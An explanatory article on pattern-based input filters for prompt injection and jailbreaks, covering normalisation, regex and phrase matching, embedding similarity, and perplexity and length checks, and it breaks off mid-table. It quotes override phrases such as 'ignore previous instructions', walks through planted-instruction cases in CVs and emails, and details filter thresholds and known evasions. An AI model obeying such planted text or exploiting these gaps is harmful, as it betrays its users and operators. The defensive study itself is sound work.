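# Detecting prompt injection and jailbreaks with pattern-based filters: what they catch and what they miss

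## What are prompt injection and jailbreaks, and where does an input filter sit?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Developers build applications on LLMs by writing instructions in ordinary English and adding whatever the user types or the application fetches. Translation tools, email assistants and programs that sort job applications can all work this way, and they take in text from people the developer doesn't know. Some of that text is written to make the model act against its purpose. An input filter checks incoming text before the model reads it. The simplest filters use lists of phrases, searches for hidden characters and a few numerical limits to look for two kinds of attack, prompt injection and jailbreaks.

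### The attacks

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions from someone it should not obey. The developer Simon Willison (2024) explained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* that he named it after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In one of his stock examples, the developer of a translation app prompts the model to translate whatever follows into French. The user types "ignore previous instructions" and asks for a pirate poem in Spanish, and the model writes the poem. This is direct prompt injection because the attacker is the user.

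Indirect prompt injection places instructions in material that the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a contract. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore previous instructions and approve the application. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the same three parties in general terms: a user with a legitimate task, an agent (a program in which a model acts for the user, often with tools), and an outside source whose author has no authority to direct the agent.

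*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) describes indirect prompt injection and demonstrates it against Bing's GPT-4 chat and code-completion engines. The consequences it lists include data theft and injections that spread from one system to another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes that the victim is often the application's own user.

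A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce what its developer trained or told it to refuse. In a typical case, a user asks for instructions for making a weapon, gets a refusal, and then asks again, telling the model to play a character who refuses nothing. NIST describes other attacks in which a search algorithm assembles a string that makes the model more likely to comply. If the attacker adds the string to the end of a request, it is called an optimised suffix, and it usually looks like gibberish.

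Security writers disagree about how the two terms relate. Willison says prompt injection requires an application that combines trusted and untrusted text, while a jailbreak targets the safety measures inside the model itself. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. NIST calls every attack by the user a "direct prompting attack". Within that category, direct prompt injection covers cases where the user's instructions follow higher-trust ones, and a jailbreak is any such attack intended to get around limits on the model's output. One prompt can be both an injection and a jailbreak. For example, many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and a user who gets the model to drop those rules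 has done both.

Jailbreaks and injections differ in a way that matters more to filter builders than the naming dispute. A jailbreak usually asks for something objectionable no matter who sends it, while an injection can be a polite, everyday sentence. Willison gives the example of an email that asks an assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. The same request would be routine if it came from the user, but from a stranger it is attempted theft. A filter that receives only the text has no information about who sent it, so it can catch the attack only if the attacker has added something more conspicuous. Willison warns buyers that a product sold for prompt injection but trained on jailbreaks may block the jailbreak and let the email through.

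### Why the model cannot sort it out

Before a model processes a prompt, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the candidate's CV reach the model as one list of numbers. Willison traces the whole problem to this practice of joining trusted instructions and untrusted input.

Parameterised queries solved the same problem for databases. The application passes the command and the user's data separately, and the database engine never runs the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent because they don't distinguish instructions from data and only predict the next token. He thinks it's quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

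Developers have tried to separate untrusted text from instructions by putting marks around it and telling the model to treat it as data. An online course made with OpenAI recommended this in 2023, but Willison soon got a model to ignore the marks with an input that left them intact. Chat formats also label text as coming from the system, the user or a tool, but research that Willison has summarised found that models judge who is speaking partly by the style of the writing. Labels and training make attacks harder, as David C acknowledges, but they don't reliably prevent them, so a check that runs before the model can still be useful.

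### Following a CV through the application

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) works through a version of the CV case. The trusted prompt asks for the candidate's strengths and weaknesses; the untrusted data is the CV, with a planted line asking for a glowing verdict. In a complete application the text would travel roughly like this:

1. The recruiter types a request. A filter can read it here, and will find nothing, because the recruiter is honest.
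2. The application opens the CV and extracts the text. White letters on a white page become plain letters at this point. A filter can read the extracted text, and this is its best chance of catching the planted line.
3. The application joins the developer's prompt, the request and the CV, and sends the result to the model. A filter could read the joined text too, but it would then also be checking the developer's own instructions, which naturally look like instructions.
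4. The model responds. In a simple application the response is a summary on a screen; in an agent it may be a call to a tool that searches a mailbox or sends an invitation. A check here is an output check, a separate defence.
5. The tool runs, and the application adds its result to the next prompt. NIST defines agents by this loop. Every result may contain text from a stranger, so an input filter has to read it before the model does.

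A filter placed only at step 1 cannot catch an indirect injection, because the attack never passes through that step. At steps 2 and 5, the same filter may not perform as well on CVs as it did on chat messages. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) caution in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that retrieved documents and tool outputs may differ statistically from the conversational prompts on which researchers usually evaluate detectors.

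### Rules, trained detectors and judges

A heuristic filter applies fixed, human-chosen rules or thresholds to input text to detect attacks, without a classifier trained on labelled attacks. Its most common component is the pattern rule, which looks for a keyword, a phrase or a regular expression (a formula that matches many variants of a string) and counts a match as evidence of an attack. Akinrele and Gowda wrote a fairly elaborate rule library, with explicitly specified rules and weights. Most rules add a fixed weight to a score when they match, but a few subtract from it, for instance when a text seems only to discuss prompt injection.

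Heuristic filters can also use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Ordinary prose scores low and random strings score high, so a high score may indicate an optimised suffix. The filter still counts as heuristic even though it uses a language model, because the model was not trained on labelled attacks and a person chooses the cut-off.

A trained detector is a classifier that has learned from labelled examples to separate attacks from harmless text. It can be simple. One baseline in Akinrele and Gowda's comparison looks only at single words and word pairs, much as a keyword filter does, but it counts as a trained detector because a statistical procedure sets the weights from examples. They also fine-tuned two more complex models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which are neural networks that represent words in context. Their hybrid, which uses a small learned model to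 combine RoBERTa's output with scores from hand-written rules, is also a trained detector.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether a text contains an attack. Unlike a phrase list, it can take meaning into account, but it requires another model call for every input. It also has to read the hostile text, which exposes it to the same attacks it is meant to detect. NIST notes that detectors built on language models can themselves be attacked, and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

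### Counting the errors

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks and 900 are harmless, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the filter flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, here 60 out of 105, or about 57%. Recall and the false-positive rate each use one row of the table, but precision uses both, so it falls when attacks become rarer even if the other two rates stay the same.

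Plain accuracy is close to useless here. This filter classifies 915 of the 1,000 inputs correctly, or 91.5%, but a filter that never flagged anything would get 90%.

Many detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the application acts. If a stricter threshold cut the flags to 40 attacks and 9 harmless inputs, recall would drop to 40%, the false-positive rate would drop to 1%, and precision would rise to about 82%. A lone keyword rule has no threshold to adjust because the phrase is either present or absent. For detectors that do have one, Akinrele and Gowda ask separately whether attacks generally score higher than harmless texts and whether the detector still catches enough attacks at a threshold users can tolerate. A detector can do well on the first question but not the second. They emphasize low false-positive rates because harmless prompts often make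 up most of real traffic, and each wrong flag interrupts legitimate work.

Papers on defences often report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve their goal. This rate can be lower than the share of attacks the filter misses (one minus recall), because an attack that gets past the filter may still fail to change the model's behaviour.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

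All these figures depend on which attacks were in the test. A static test set is a fixed list of attacks, written without reference to the detector being tested. Public collections make such tests easy to run and repeat. Careful researchers hold some collections back from training, as Akinrele and Gowda did, to test the detector on attacks from sources it hasn't learned from. This guards against memorisation, but it doesn't test the detector against an attacker who adapts, because the prompts stay the same whatever the detector blocks.

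An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to what the detector blocks. The simplest way around a phrase list is to reword the attack, and David C warns against relying on such lists because the possible rewordings are endless. Researchers can automate this with a program that proposes an attack, observes how the defended system responds, and revises. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a large experiment of this kind, *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025). One of its automated attackers had 32 sessions of five rounds each against a defended system. The experiment covered 12 published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The defences used several techniques, so the result does not directly measure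 how keyword filters perform, but it is a good reason to distrust a low attack success rate for a fixed list.

NIST wants people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, but concedes that this is slow and difficult, which helps explain why new defences often look stronger than they are. Static test results are still useful because some attackers copy known prompts. An attacker who plants text on a web page may also never learn which applications blocked it, and so has little information to use in adapting the attack. Attackers who do probe a system leave traces. David C expects that they will usually need several attempts to refine an attack, and recommends logging enough of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls to notice the failed ones.

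## How does a keyword or pattern filter work, step by step?

Copied attacks are the easiest for a phrase list to find, but even a copy can contain extra line breaks, unusual characters or a spelling mistake, any of which prevents a character-by-character match. Most pattern filters therefore convert the text to a standard form before searching it. They then turn any matches into a score or a yes-or-no answer, and log, edit or reject the input accordingly.

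*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages for a customer-support chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* includes a much smaller filter, written as sample Python code that a reader can trace by hand. The code has several flaws that other developers could easily repeat.

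### Normalisation

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has several numbers for what a reader would call the same letter. East Asian typesetting, for example, uses wide versions of the Latin alphabet. Unicode folding replaces these variants with the ordinary letter, and filters usually convert capitals to lower case at the same time, so one rule covers all the versions. Standard folding doesn't merge letters from different alphabets that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". A filter needs a separate table to map those, and the table will also rewrite Russian text, where the Cyrillic letters are correct.

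Some characters are invisible, such as those that mark where a line may break or set the direction of Arabic and Hebrew text. Placed inside a keyword, such a character prevents a match even though the word looks normal on the screen. Removing the character restores the word. The developer jinnu92, in a personal guide to securing these applications, gives a pattern that finds fifteen of these characters. But Persian spelling needs one of the fifteen, and another joins the symbols that make up many emoji. Deleting these characters can therefore damage a harmless message, and counting them as evidence of an attack would be worse.

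Collapsing spaces is less risky. OWASP's code replaces every run of spaces, tabs and line breaks with a single space, which repairs phrases split across lines, as often happens in text extracted from a PDF. This doesn't repair words with spaces between their letters, which OWASP includes among its test attacks. To repair those, a filter has to delete all spaces, which runs neighbouring words together. For example, "Read minutes" becomes "readminutes", which contains "admin", one of the keywords in OWASP's code.

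Ahmed and colleagues also decode text in two common encodings, Base64 and URL encoding. Base64 represents any data with 64 plain characters. URL encoding takes characters that a web address can't contain and replaces them with a percent sign and two digits or letters. Models can often read encoded text, so an encoded attack may work even though no phrase rule matches it. Decoding the text recovers the original phrase so that the filter can find it. OWASP also recommends decoding suspicious content, although its sample filter doesn't do it.

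Decoding is harder to limit than the other steps because software often can't tell which text is encoded. The word "password", for example, is valid Base64 because it has eight characters, all of them permitted, so a decoder will turn it into six meaningless bytes. A filter can try to decode every plausible run of characters, or it can set a minimum length and miss short encoded segments. Encodings can also be nested. If a filter tries four decodings and then tries the same four on each result, it may have 21 versions of the text to search: the original, four decoded once and sixteen decoded twice. This takes time, especially when the input includes large attachments, and each version is another chance for a false match. For instance, once a filter decodes an attached security newsletter, the filter's rules will match any attacks quoted in it.

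Filters can look for misspelled keywords because language models, like people, can often read a word with scrambled middle letters. OWASP's code compares each word of the input with six keywords. It reports a match if the word has the same length as a keyword, the same first and last letters, and the same letters in between in any order. The code doesn't check that the word is misspelled, so a correctly spelled keyword also matches. The keywords include "system" and "delete", so the filter as printed would reject a customer's message saying that their heating system has broken down.

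Open Identity Platform (2026) avoids this problem in its filter for a gateway, a program that passes requests on to a model. The code only corrects the spelling of a scrambled keyword, and the matching stage then determines whether to flag the text. The word "system" alone doesn't trigger the filter, as long as the rules look for phrases. The code also skips words of fewer than four letters, which people rarely misread in this way. Neither version can distinguish real words that differ only in the order of their middle letters, such as "trial" and "trail", if one is a keyword.

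A developer must also decide which text to send to the model. In Ahmed and colleagues' design, the model receives the normalised text, so it reads exactly what the filter checked, including any damage from normalisation. OWASP's code also sends the normalised text, and one of its cleaning steps shortens any run of four or more identical characters to a single one. An invoice total written as 10000 would reach the model as 10. A developer can instead search a cleaned copy and forward the original. This preserves the invoice total, but the model then reads characters that the filter removed before checking.

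The order of the stages also affects what the filter catches. OWASP's pipeline runs its blocking check on the raw input before cleaning the text, so the cleaning cannot help the check find anything.

### Matching

A fixed phrase matches only if the text contains the same characters in the same order, with nothing in between. For example, one of the lists in OWASP's code contains "ignore instructions", which doesn't match "ignore previous instructions" because of the extra word.

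A regular expression allows for some variation. OWASP's expression for the same attack is `ignore\s+(all\s+)?previous\s+instructions?`. The symbol `\s+` stands for one or more spaces or line breaks. The first question mark makes "all" optional, and the second does the same for the final "s". A separate setting makes the search ignore capitalization. This rule covers four wordings with any spacing, but it matches only when the three main words appear in that order with nothing else between them.

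Proximity rules, which Ahmed and colleagues use alongside regular expressions, are looser. One might require "ignore" and "instructions" to appear within five words of each other. It would match many phrasings of the attack, but it would also match a harmless note from a customer asking the company to ignore typos in the assembly instructions.

Another approach is to write out the variations in advance. To search the web for injections, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected recurring attack sentences and swapped in alternative verbs, targets, identities and policy terms, producing 3,963 distinct phrases. Such lists grow quickly, since six verbs, five adjectives and four nouns make 120 combinations. The advantage is that every match points to one exact phrase that a person can read.

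Searching for thousands of phrases separately would be slow. On a page of 10,000 characters, testing each of 3,963 phrases at each position takes more than 39 million comparisons, even if nearly all of them fail at the first letter. Khodayari and colleagues used the Aho–Corasick algorithm instead, which looks for all the phrases in a single pass. It works as follows:

1. Before any text arrives, the program arranges the phrases in a tree with one character per branch. Phrases with the same beginning share branches until they differ.
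2. At each point in the tree, the program stores a fallback link. The link leads to the longest ending of the characters read so far that is also the beginning of some phrase in the tree.
3. The program reads the input one character at a time and follows the matching branch. If there is no such branch, it follows fallback links until it finds one or returns to the start of the tree.
4. Whenever it reaches the end of a phrase, it records a match, including any shorter phrase that ends at the same place.

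Suppose the list contains "ignore previous instructions" and "previous employer", and the input is "ignore previous employer". The program matches the attack phrase up to the space after "previous", but the next letter, "e", doesn't fit. It then follows the fallback link to the same point in "previous employer", because it has already read "previous" and the space. From there it matches the rest of the second phrase without rereading anything. The number of steps grows with the length of the input and the number of matches, and adding phrases to the list barely changes it.

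Regular expressions don't fit into such a tree directly. A common solution is to take a short fixed piece from each expression, search for all the pieces in one pass, and run a full expression only where its piece appears. YARA, a tool that analysts have used for two decades to recognise malicious software, works this way. A YARA rule has a name, a set of strings or regular expressions, and a condition that sets how many must appear and in what combination.

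*Vigil*, a 2023 open-source scanner by deadbits, applies YARA rules to prompts. Developers can run it as a Python library or as a separate service, and they can add their own rules. For the textbook phrase, the sample output in its documentation gives the name of the matching rule and its category, "Instruction Bypass". With pattern rules, someone investigating a wrong flag can find the rule responsible and change it, whereas a neural network's score comes with no such explanation.

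### The main rule families

Ahmed and colleagues sort their rules into three families. Instruction override covers text that tells the model to abandon its earlier instructions. Role change, which they call role hijacking, covers text that gives the model a new identity or claims that its limits no longer apply. Prompt extraction covers attempts to make the model print its system prompt, which may contain confidential business rules. OWASP's four regular expressions cover the same three families on a much smaller scale.

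Some developers add rules for forged system messages. Chat formats use markers to label messages, and if an attacker types one into an ordinary message, the model may treat the words after it as the developer's. Two of the seven expressions in jinnu92's list match these markers. A DZone article about a Python tool called promptsanitizer also lists them as a separate category. Developers need to review these rules regularly because different model families use different markers.

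| Rule family | What the rules look for | Harmless text that could match |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | A verb such as "ignore" together with a reference to earlier instructions | A lesson about prompt injection |
| Role change | A statement of what the model now is, or a claim that it has entered a special mode | A question quoting the message that Android phones show when someone unlocks the developer settings |
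| Prompt extraction | A verb such as "reveal" or "repeat" together with a word for the prompt | A programmer's question about writing a system prompt |
| Forged system message | The markers that separate messages in a chat format | A bug report about that chat format |

Small decisions in writing a rule affect how widely it matches. OWASP's extraction rule requires the verb and the noun to be next to each other, which they seldom are in normal English. The list by jinnu92 includes a much broader rule that matches any mention of "system prompt". A filter with that rule would flag most conversations about building a chatbot.

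The choice of families can also depend on where the text comes from. Ahmed and colleagues apply all three to the user's messages. For documents that the chatbot retrieves, they keep only the rules for instruction override and role change, reasoning that planted text is most likely to use those. Their main filter reads only the user's message, so the document scan has to catch any indirect injections.

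### Similarity to stored attacks

All these rules need particular words. A filter can loosen that requirement by storing past attacks and measuring how close a new input comes to any of them. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them when each list is treated as an arrow in space. The value is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if they have little in common. In Gakh's *Performance Comparison of Early Prompt Injection Detection Solutions* (2024), a master's thesis on three such tools, an input counts as malicious if it is close enough to a stored attack.

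Vigil's sample output shows how similarity search extends a signature. The scanner compares the textbook phrase with its stored attacks and reports the distance to each of the five nearest, where zero means identical. The phrase itself is stored, so its distance is almost exactly zero. The other four, at distances of about 0.03 to 0.07, replace "previous" with a synonym, and one also drops the plural. A filter that matches fixed phrases would miss all four variants unless someone had listed them, but a similarity search with a cut-off of, say, 0.1 would find them from one stored example.

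Comparing embeddings is still a form of signature matching, because the filter can only recognise attacks that resemble ones it has on file. It is also heuristic, since nobody trains it on labelled attacks. A looser similarity cut-off catches freer rewordings but also flags harmless sentences on the same subject. If the application makes a single embedding for a three-page CV, one planted line will hardly affect it, so the application should split long documents and compare each piece with the stored attacks.

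Rebuff was an early tool that combined stored attacks with fixed rules. Pienaar and Anver (2023) introduced it in *Rebuff*, a post on the blog of LangChain, which makes a widely used library for building LLM applications. They described it as "self-hardening", with four layers: heuristics, an LLM judge, a database of attack embeddings, and canary words. A canary word is a secret string that the application adds to its prompt and that should never appear in the model's output. If it does, the input has probably tricked the model into leaking its prompt, and Rebuff stores an embedding of that input to recognise similar ones later. The project's documentation, *Rebuff*, calls this "Attack Signature Learning".

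An injection that makes an assistant forward a sales report doesn't expose the canary word, so Rebuff doesn't add it to the database or learn from it. Pienaar and Anver warned that the tool as a whole could miss attacks and raise false alarms, and they advised developers to treat the model's output as untrusted whether or not they used Rebuff.

Rebuff is no longer maintained. Protect AI, a security company, licensed it as open source along with two other tools in October 2023, according to Dark Reading's *Protect AI Releases 3 AI/ML Security Tools as Open Source* (2023). The last release came out in January 2024, and Protect AI archived the code on 16 May 2025, as Cankurt reports in *Rebuff*, a review of the tool. Consistent with this, Ecosyste.ms, an index of public code repositories, dates the last code change to 7 August 2024 and did not yet mark the repository as archived in mid-May 2025.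 Rebuff's successor, LLM Guard, is also no longer maintained.

Vigil has gone even longer without a code change. As of spring 2025, the last one Ecosyste.ms had recorded was on 31 January 2024. The documentation calls the tool experimental, and its creator, Adam M. Swanda, told Help Net Security for its article *Vigil* that he meant it more as a demonstration than for direct use in production. Developers can still install either tool, but signatures and stored attacks from 2024 won't include anything attackers have invented since.

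Work on combining readable rules with matching by meaning continued after both projects ended. In the security conference talk *Detecting GenAI Threats at Scale with YARA-Like Semantic Rules*, Nabeel (2026) introduced SCIARA, an open-source library whose rules look like YARA rules but match on meaning. A summary of the talk reports a volume of millions of web addresses a day and a cost almost 99% lower than sending everything to a language model. Those figures describe speed and cost, not how many attacks the rules find.

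### Scores and thresholds

The simplest filter flags an input as an attack if it matches even one pattern. This works tolerably for a long, unusual phrase, but not for words like "system" and "password", which are weak evidence on their own and somewhat stronger evidence together.

OWASP's code handles such words with a separate risk score. Each of six keywords adds one point if it appears anywhere in the input, and each of three fixed phrases adds two. An input with three or more points goes to a person for review. The textbook phrase scores zero here because the nearest fixed phrase lacks the word "previous". The harmless question "Why does the admin system reject my password?" scores three. The subtracting rules in Akinrele and Gowda's library would help with some harmless questions, but not with this one. Nobody derived OWASP's weights from data, so a developer who adopts them should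 expect to adjust them after seeing real messages.

Rebuff keeps its scores separate. Pienaar and Anver give the scores for a one-line attack that tells the model to drop earlier requests and delete a database table: about 0.75 from the heuristics, 1.0 from the LLM judge and 0.81 from the similarity search against stored attacks. With the cut-offs in Cankurt's example settings (0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 respectively), the heuristics and the judge would flag the attack, but the similarity search would not. One flag is enough for the application to block the input, so the attack would fail. For the same reason, a false alarm from any one layer can block a harmless message.

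Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, merge pattern matching and similarity into one number. In their system, a language model classifies network traffic with the help of records of earlier traffic, and an attacker may have planted instructions in some of those records. Each record receives the following score:

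score = 0.5 × (1 if any regular expression matches, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × (highest cosine similarity to any example attack)

A record that matches an expression and has a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.95. Without the match, it would score 0.45. Further matches don't raise the score, and a record that matches nothing can't score above 0.5, however closely it resembles a known attack.

The system adds this injection score to two other measures of suspicion, multiplies the total by 0.3, and subtracts the result from the record's retrieval score, which determines which records the model will read. It doesn't compare the injection score with a threshold. Suppose a planted record has a retrieval score of 0.80 and an injection score of 0.95, a clean record has 0.60 and 0.15, and the other measures are zero. The planted record drops to 0.515 and the clean one to 0.555, so the clean record now ranks higher.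 Almost every record slightly resembles an attack and has its score lowered a little, but this does no harm because only the order matters.

The published results don't show that this formula contributed much to robustness. Injected instructions changed the model's classification in 0.6% to 2.4% of cases when the system retrieved several records, compared with 35% to 55% when it retrieved only one. Apurba and colleagues attribute that difference to retrieving several records. When they tested the components separately, a check for records whose label doesn't fit their content contributed most to robustness.

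### Logging, redacting and blocking

After the filter returns a result, the application has to act on it. Ahmed and colleagues define three responses based on the confidence level of the match, and let each operator set the thresholds between them.

If the match is weak, the system flags the input and passes it to the model. The flag stays with the request until the output check, which refers the response to a person. The system also logs the session, the mechanism that reacted, the action taken and the time. If one session triggers too many reactions within a certain number of turns, the operator receives an alert. The operator also receives an alert when reactions rise unusually across all sessions, which could indicate an automated campaign. A rule that is too unreliable for blocking can still be useful in these counts, because a false match there has little effect on the user.

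Redaction replaces the matching words with a neutral placeholder and sends the rest to the model. A placeholder is safer than deletion, which can join the words on either side into a new phrase. But redaction removes only what the rule matched, which is often not the harmful part. In the translation example, the model would still receive the request for a pirate poem in Spanish, along with the placeholder, and may well write the poem. In OWASP's pipeline, redaction rarely happens, because the blocking check has already rejected every input that matches the same expressions. Redaction can affect only phrases that appear when the cleaning step shortens repeated characters.

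Blocking rejects the whole input. Ahmed and colleagues reply to the user with a generic refusal, which also avoids revealing the rule. For a retrieved document, they drop the suspicious passage or let it through with a warning label for the model. Apurba and colleagues prefer to demote a record because the model then keeps a wider range of material, and demotion worked better than removal in their tests.

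### Three inputs and one small rule set

A hypothetical filter uses OWASP's four regular expressions, without the misspelling check, and calculates the combined score with Apurba and colleagues' formula. It receives three inputs. The first is the textbook attack, "ignore previous instructions", followed by a request for a poem. The second is a student's question, "Why does 'ignore previous instructions' work on chatbots?" The third is a reworded attack that contains none of the phrases in the rules and politely asks the model to set its task aside and write the poem.

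Normalisation changes nothing important in any of them. If it also stripped punctuation, as some filters do, it would delete the quotation marks from the student's question, and with them the clearest sign that the student is quoting the phrase. The four expressions then match the textbook attack and the question, for exactly the same reason, and they don't match the reworded attack. With invented but plausible similarities, the scores look like this:

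| Input | Expression matches | Highest similarity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook attack | Yes | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Student's question | Yes | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Reworded attack | No | 0.70 | 0.35 |

A threshold of 0.5 flags the textbook attack and the question but misses the reworded attack. Lowering it to 0.3 catches both attacks but still flags the question. At 0.92, the filter no longer flags the question, but only because the question's similarity happens to be slightly lower than the textbook attack's. It still misses the reworded attack.

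Better embeddings would not solve this. As long as similarities lie between 0 and 1, the expression match gives the question a score of at least 0.5, while the reworded attack, which has no match, scores at most 0.5. No threshold can therefore flag the attack and pass the question. A rule that subtracts points for quotation marks or for words like "why does" could let the student's question through, but it would not raise the attack's score. Restoring OWASP's misspelling check would catch the reworded attack only if it contained one of the six keywords, in which case the filter would also block the customer with the broken heating system.

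The effect of the filter's mistakes depends on what the application does with a match. If it blocks every match, the student gets a refusal, while the reworded attack reaches the model and the filter doesn't log it. If it only flags matches, the student gets an answer, but both attacks reach the model, and only the textbook one is flagged for the output check.

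## How do perplexity and length checks work?

Phrase lists are of little use against optimised suffixes, because the programs that generate these suffixes produce a different string each time. The suffixes usually have high perplexity, so a filter can check for that instead. Some filters also consider input length. One widely available check flags long text with unusually low perplexity, meaning that it is easy to predict.

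### Calculating perplexity

To score a text, the filter looks up the probability that a language model gave to each token that actually came next. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the standard formula for a text of t tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/t) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₜ) )

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The formula averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and exp then undoes the logarithm.

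Suppose the four tokens of a short string have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their negative natural logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39, which average 1.39 and give a perplexity of 4. The score would be the same if the model had given each token a probability of 1/4. If a typing error replaces the last token with one whose probability is 1/16,384, the average rises to 3.47 and the perplexity to 32, although the other three tokens are unchanged.

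Real scores can jump in the same way. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) lists the perplexity of three sentences under GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. "This film is good" scores 137, "This film is bad" scores 237, and "This film is goodd", with one extra letter, scores 1,045. The misspelling raised the score much more than reversing the sentence's meaning did. A perplexity filter measures how unusual the wording is and does not directly measure what the writer wants.

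The score also depends on the model, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. Models also have a maximum input length, which is 1,024 tokens for GPT-2. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows how to score longer texts with a sliding window, a section of fixed size that moves along the text.

### The first filters

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method for generating optimised suffixes. It starts with a meaningless suffix and repeatedly replaces tokens, looking for changes that make a model more likely to comply. The code was public, so other researchers could soon produce these attacks and test defences against them.

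Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 such prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and all the prompts they regarded as real attacks scored above 200. They set aside a small group that still had the starting suffix of 20 exclamation marks. Those prompts scored below 18 because repetition is easy to predict.

For comparison, the two researchers scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Normal English usually scored low, but some harmless prompts scored about ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, especially ones with foreign words, formulas, code or spelling mistakes. A threshold low enough to catch the attacks would also have flagged many harmless prompts.

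Length helped to separate attacks from harmless prompts. The attacks were fairly long because each added a suffix to a complete request, while many of the harmless prompts with extreme perplexity scores were very short. Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length in tokens. Its F2 score, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight, was 94.2% on the test set, compared with 87.2% for a plain perplexity threshold of 1,000.

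The filter caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, because their perplexity was similar to that of ordinary prompts.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tests two versions of a perplexity filter. One scores the whole prompt. The other divides it into windows of 10 tokens and flags the prompt if any window scores above the threshold. The threshold for each version is the highest score found in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English. Plain harmful requests therefore pass by design, and only an adversarial string added to the request can trigger the filter.

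Checking perplexity in windows helps because an average over the whole message can hide a short stretch of gibberish. Suppose a message has 180 tokens of normal prose with a perplexity of 20, followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 5,000. The whole message has a perplexity of only about 35, which looks harmless, but a window placed over the suffix gives 5,000. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* extends this idea to individual tokens.

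Both of Jain and colleagues' filters caught almost all attacks when the attackers made no effort to keep their text fluent. At most 1% of these attacks passed the whole-prompt filter on any of the five models tested. However, the whole-prompt filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from about 2.5% to 16%, depending on the model. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one user query in ten, and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

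### The two checks in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source library for adding checks to LLM applications. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes two perplexity checks in the library, both using GPT-2 Large. If either score is above its threshold, the library treats the input as a jailbreak attempt.

The first check divides the prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is above 89.79. Long, fluent prompts score high, and these include many handwritten jailbreaks, such as those that describe a character at length before making the actual request.

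NVIDIA doesn't specify the unit of length, but it is most likely characters. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*, a reference page for the code, the function receives the prompt as a Python string, and Python measures the length of a string in characters. If so, the check flags a prompt of 1,800 characters (about 300 words) with a perplexity of 20, which scores 90, and passes a prompt of the same length with a perplexity of 60, which scores 30.

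Dividing length by perplexity makes the check very dependent on length. A 500-character jailbreak triggers it only if its perplexity is below 5.6, so most short attacks will pass. A 6,000-character CV triggers it at any perplexity below about 67. NVIDIA considers the check generally safe for simple question answering and for applications that retrieve documents. That is plausible for users' short questions, but much less so if the application also runs the check on the retrieved documents.

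The second check calculates the perplexity of the beginning and the end of the input separately, and flags the input if either value is above 1,845.65. It applies only to inputs of more than 20 words, which excludes the very short prompts that caused problems for Alon and Kamfonas. Because it scores the ends separately, a long normal request can't hide a suffix by lowering the average. But the check may miss an unreadable string in the middle of a long document.

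The following inputs, with invented perplexities, show how differently the two checks behave:

| Input | Characters | Perplexity | Length ÷ perplexity | Highest perplexity at either end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, fluent role-play jailbreak | 1,800 | 20 | 90 | 40 | First check flags it |
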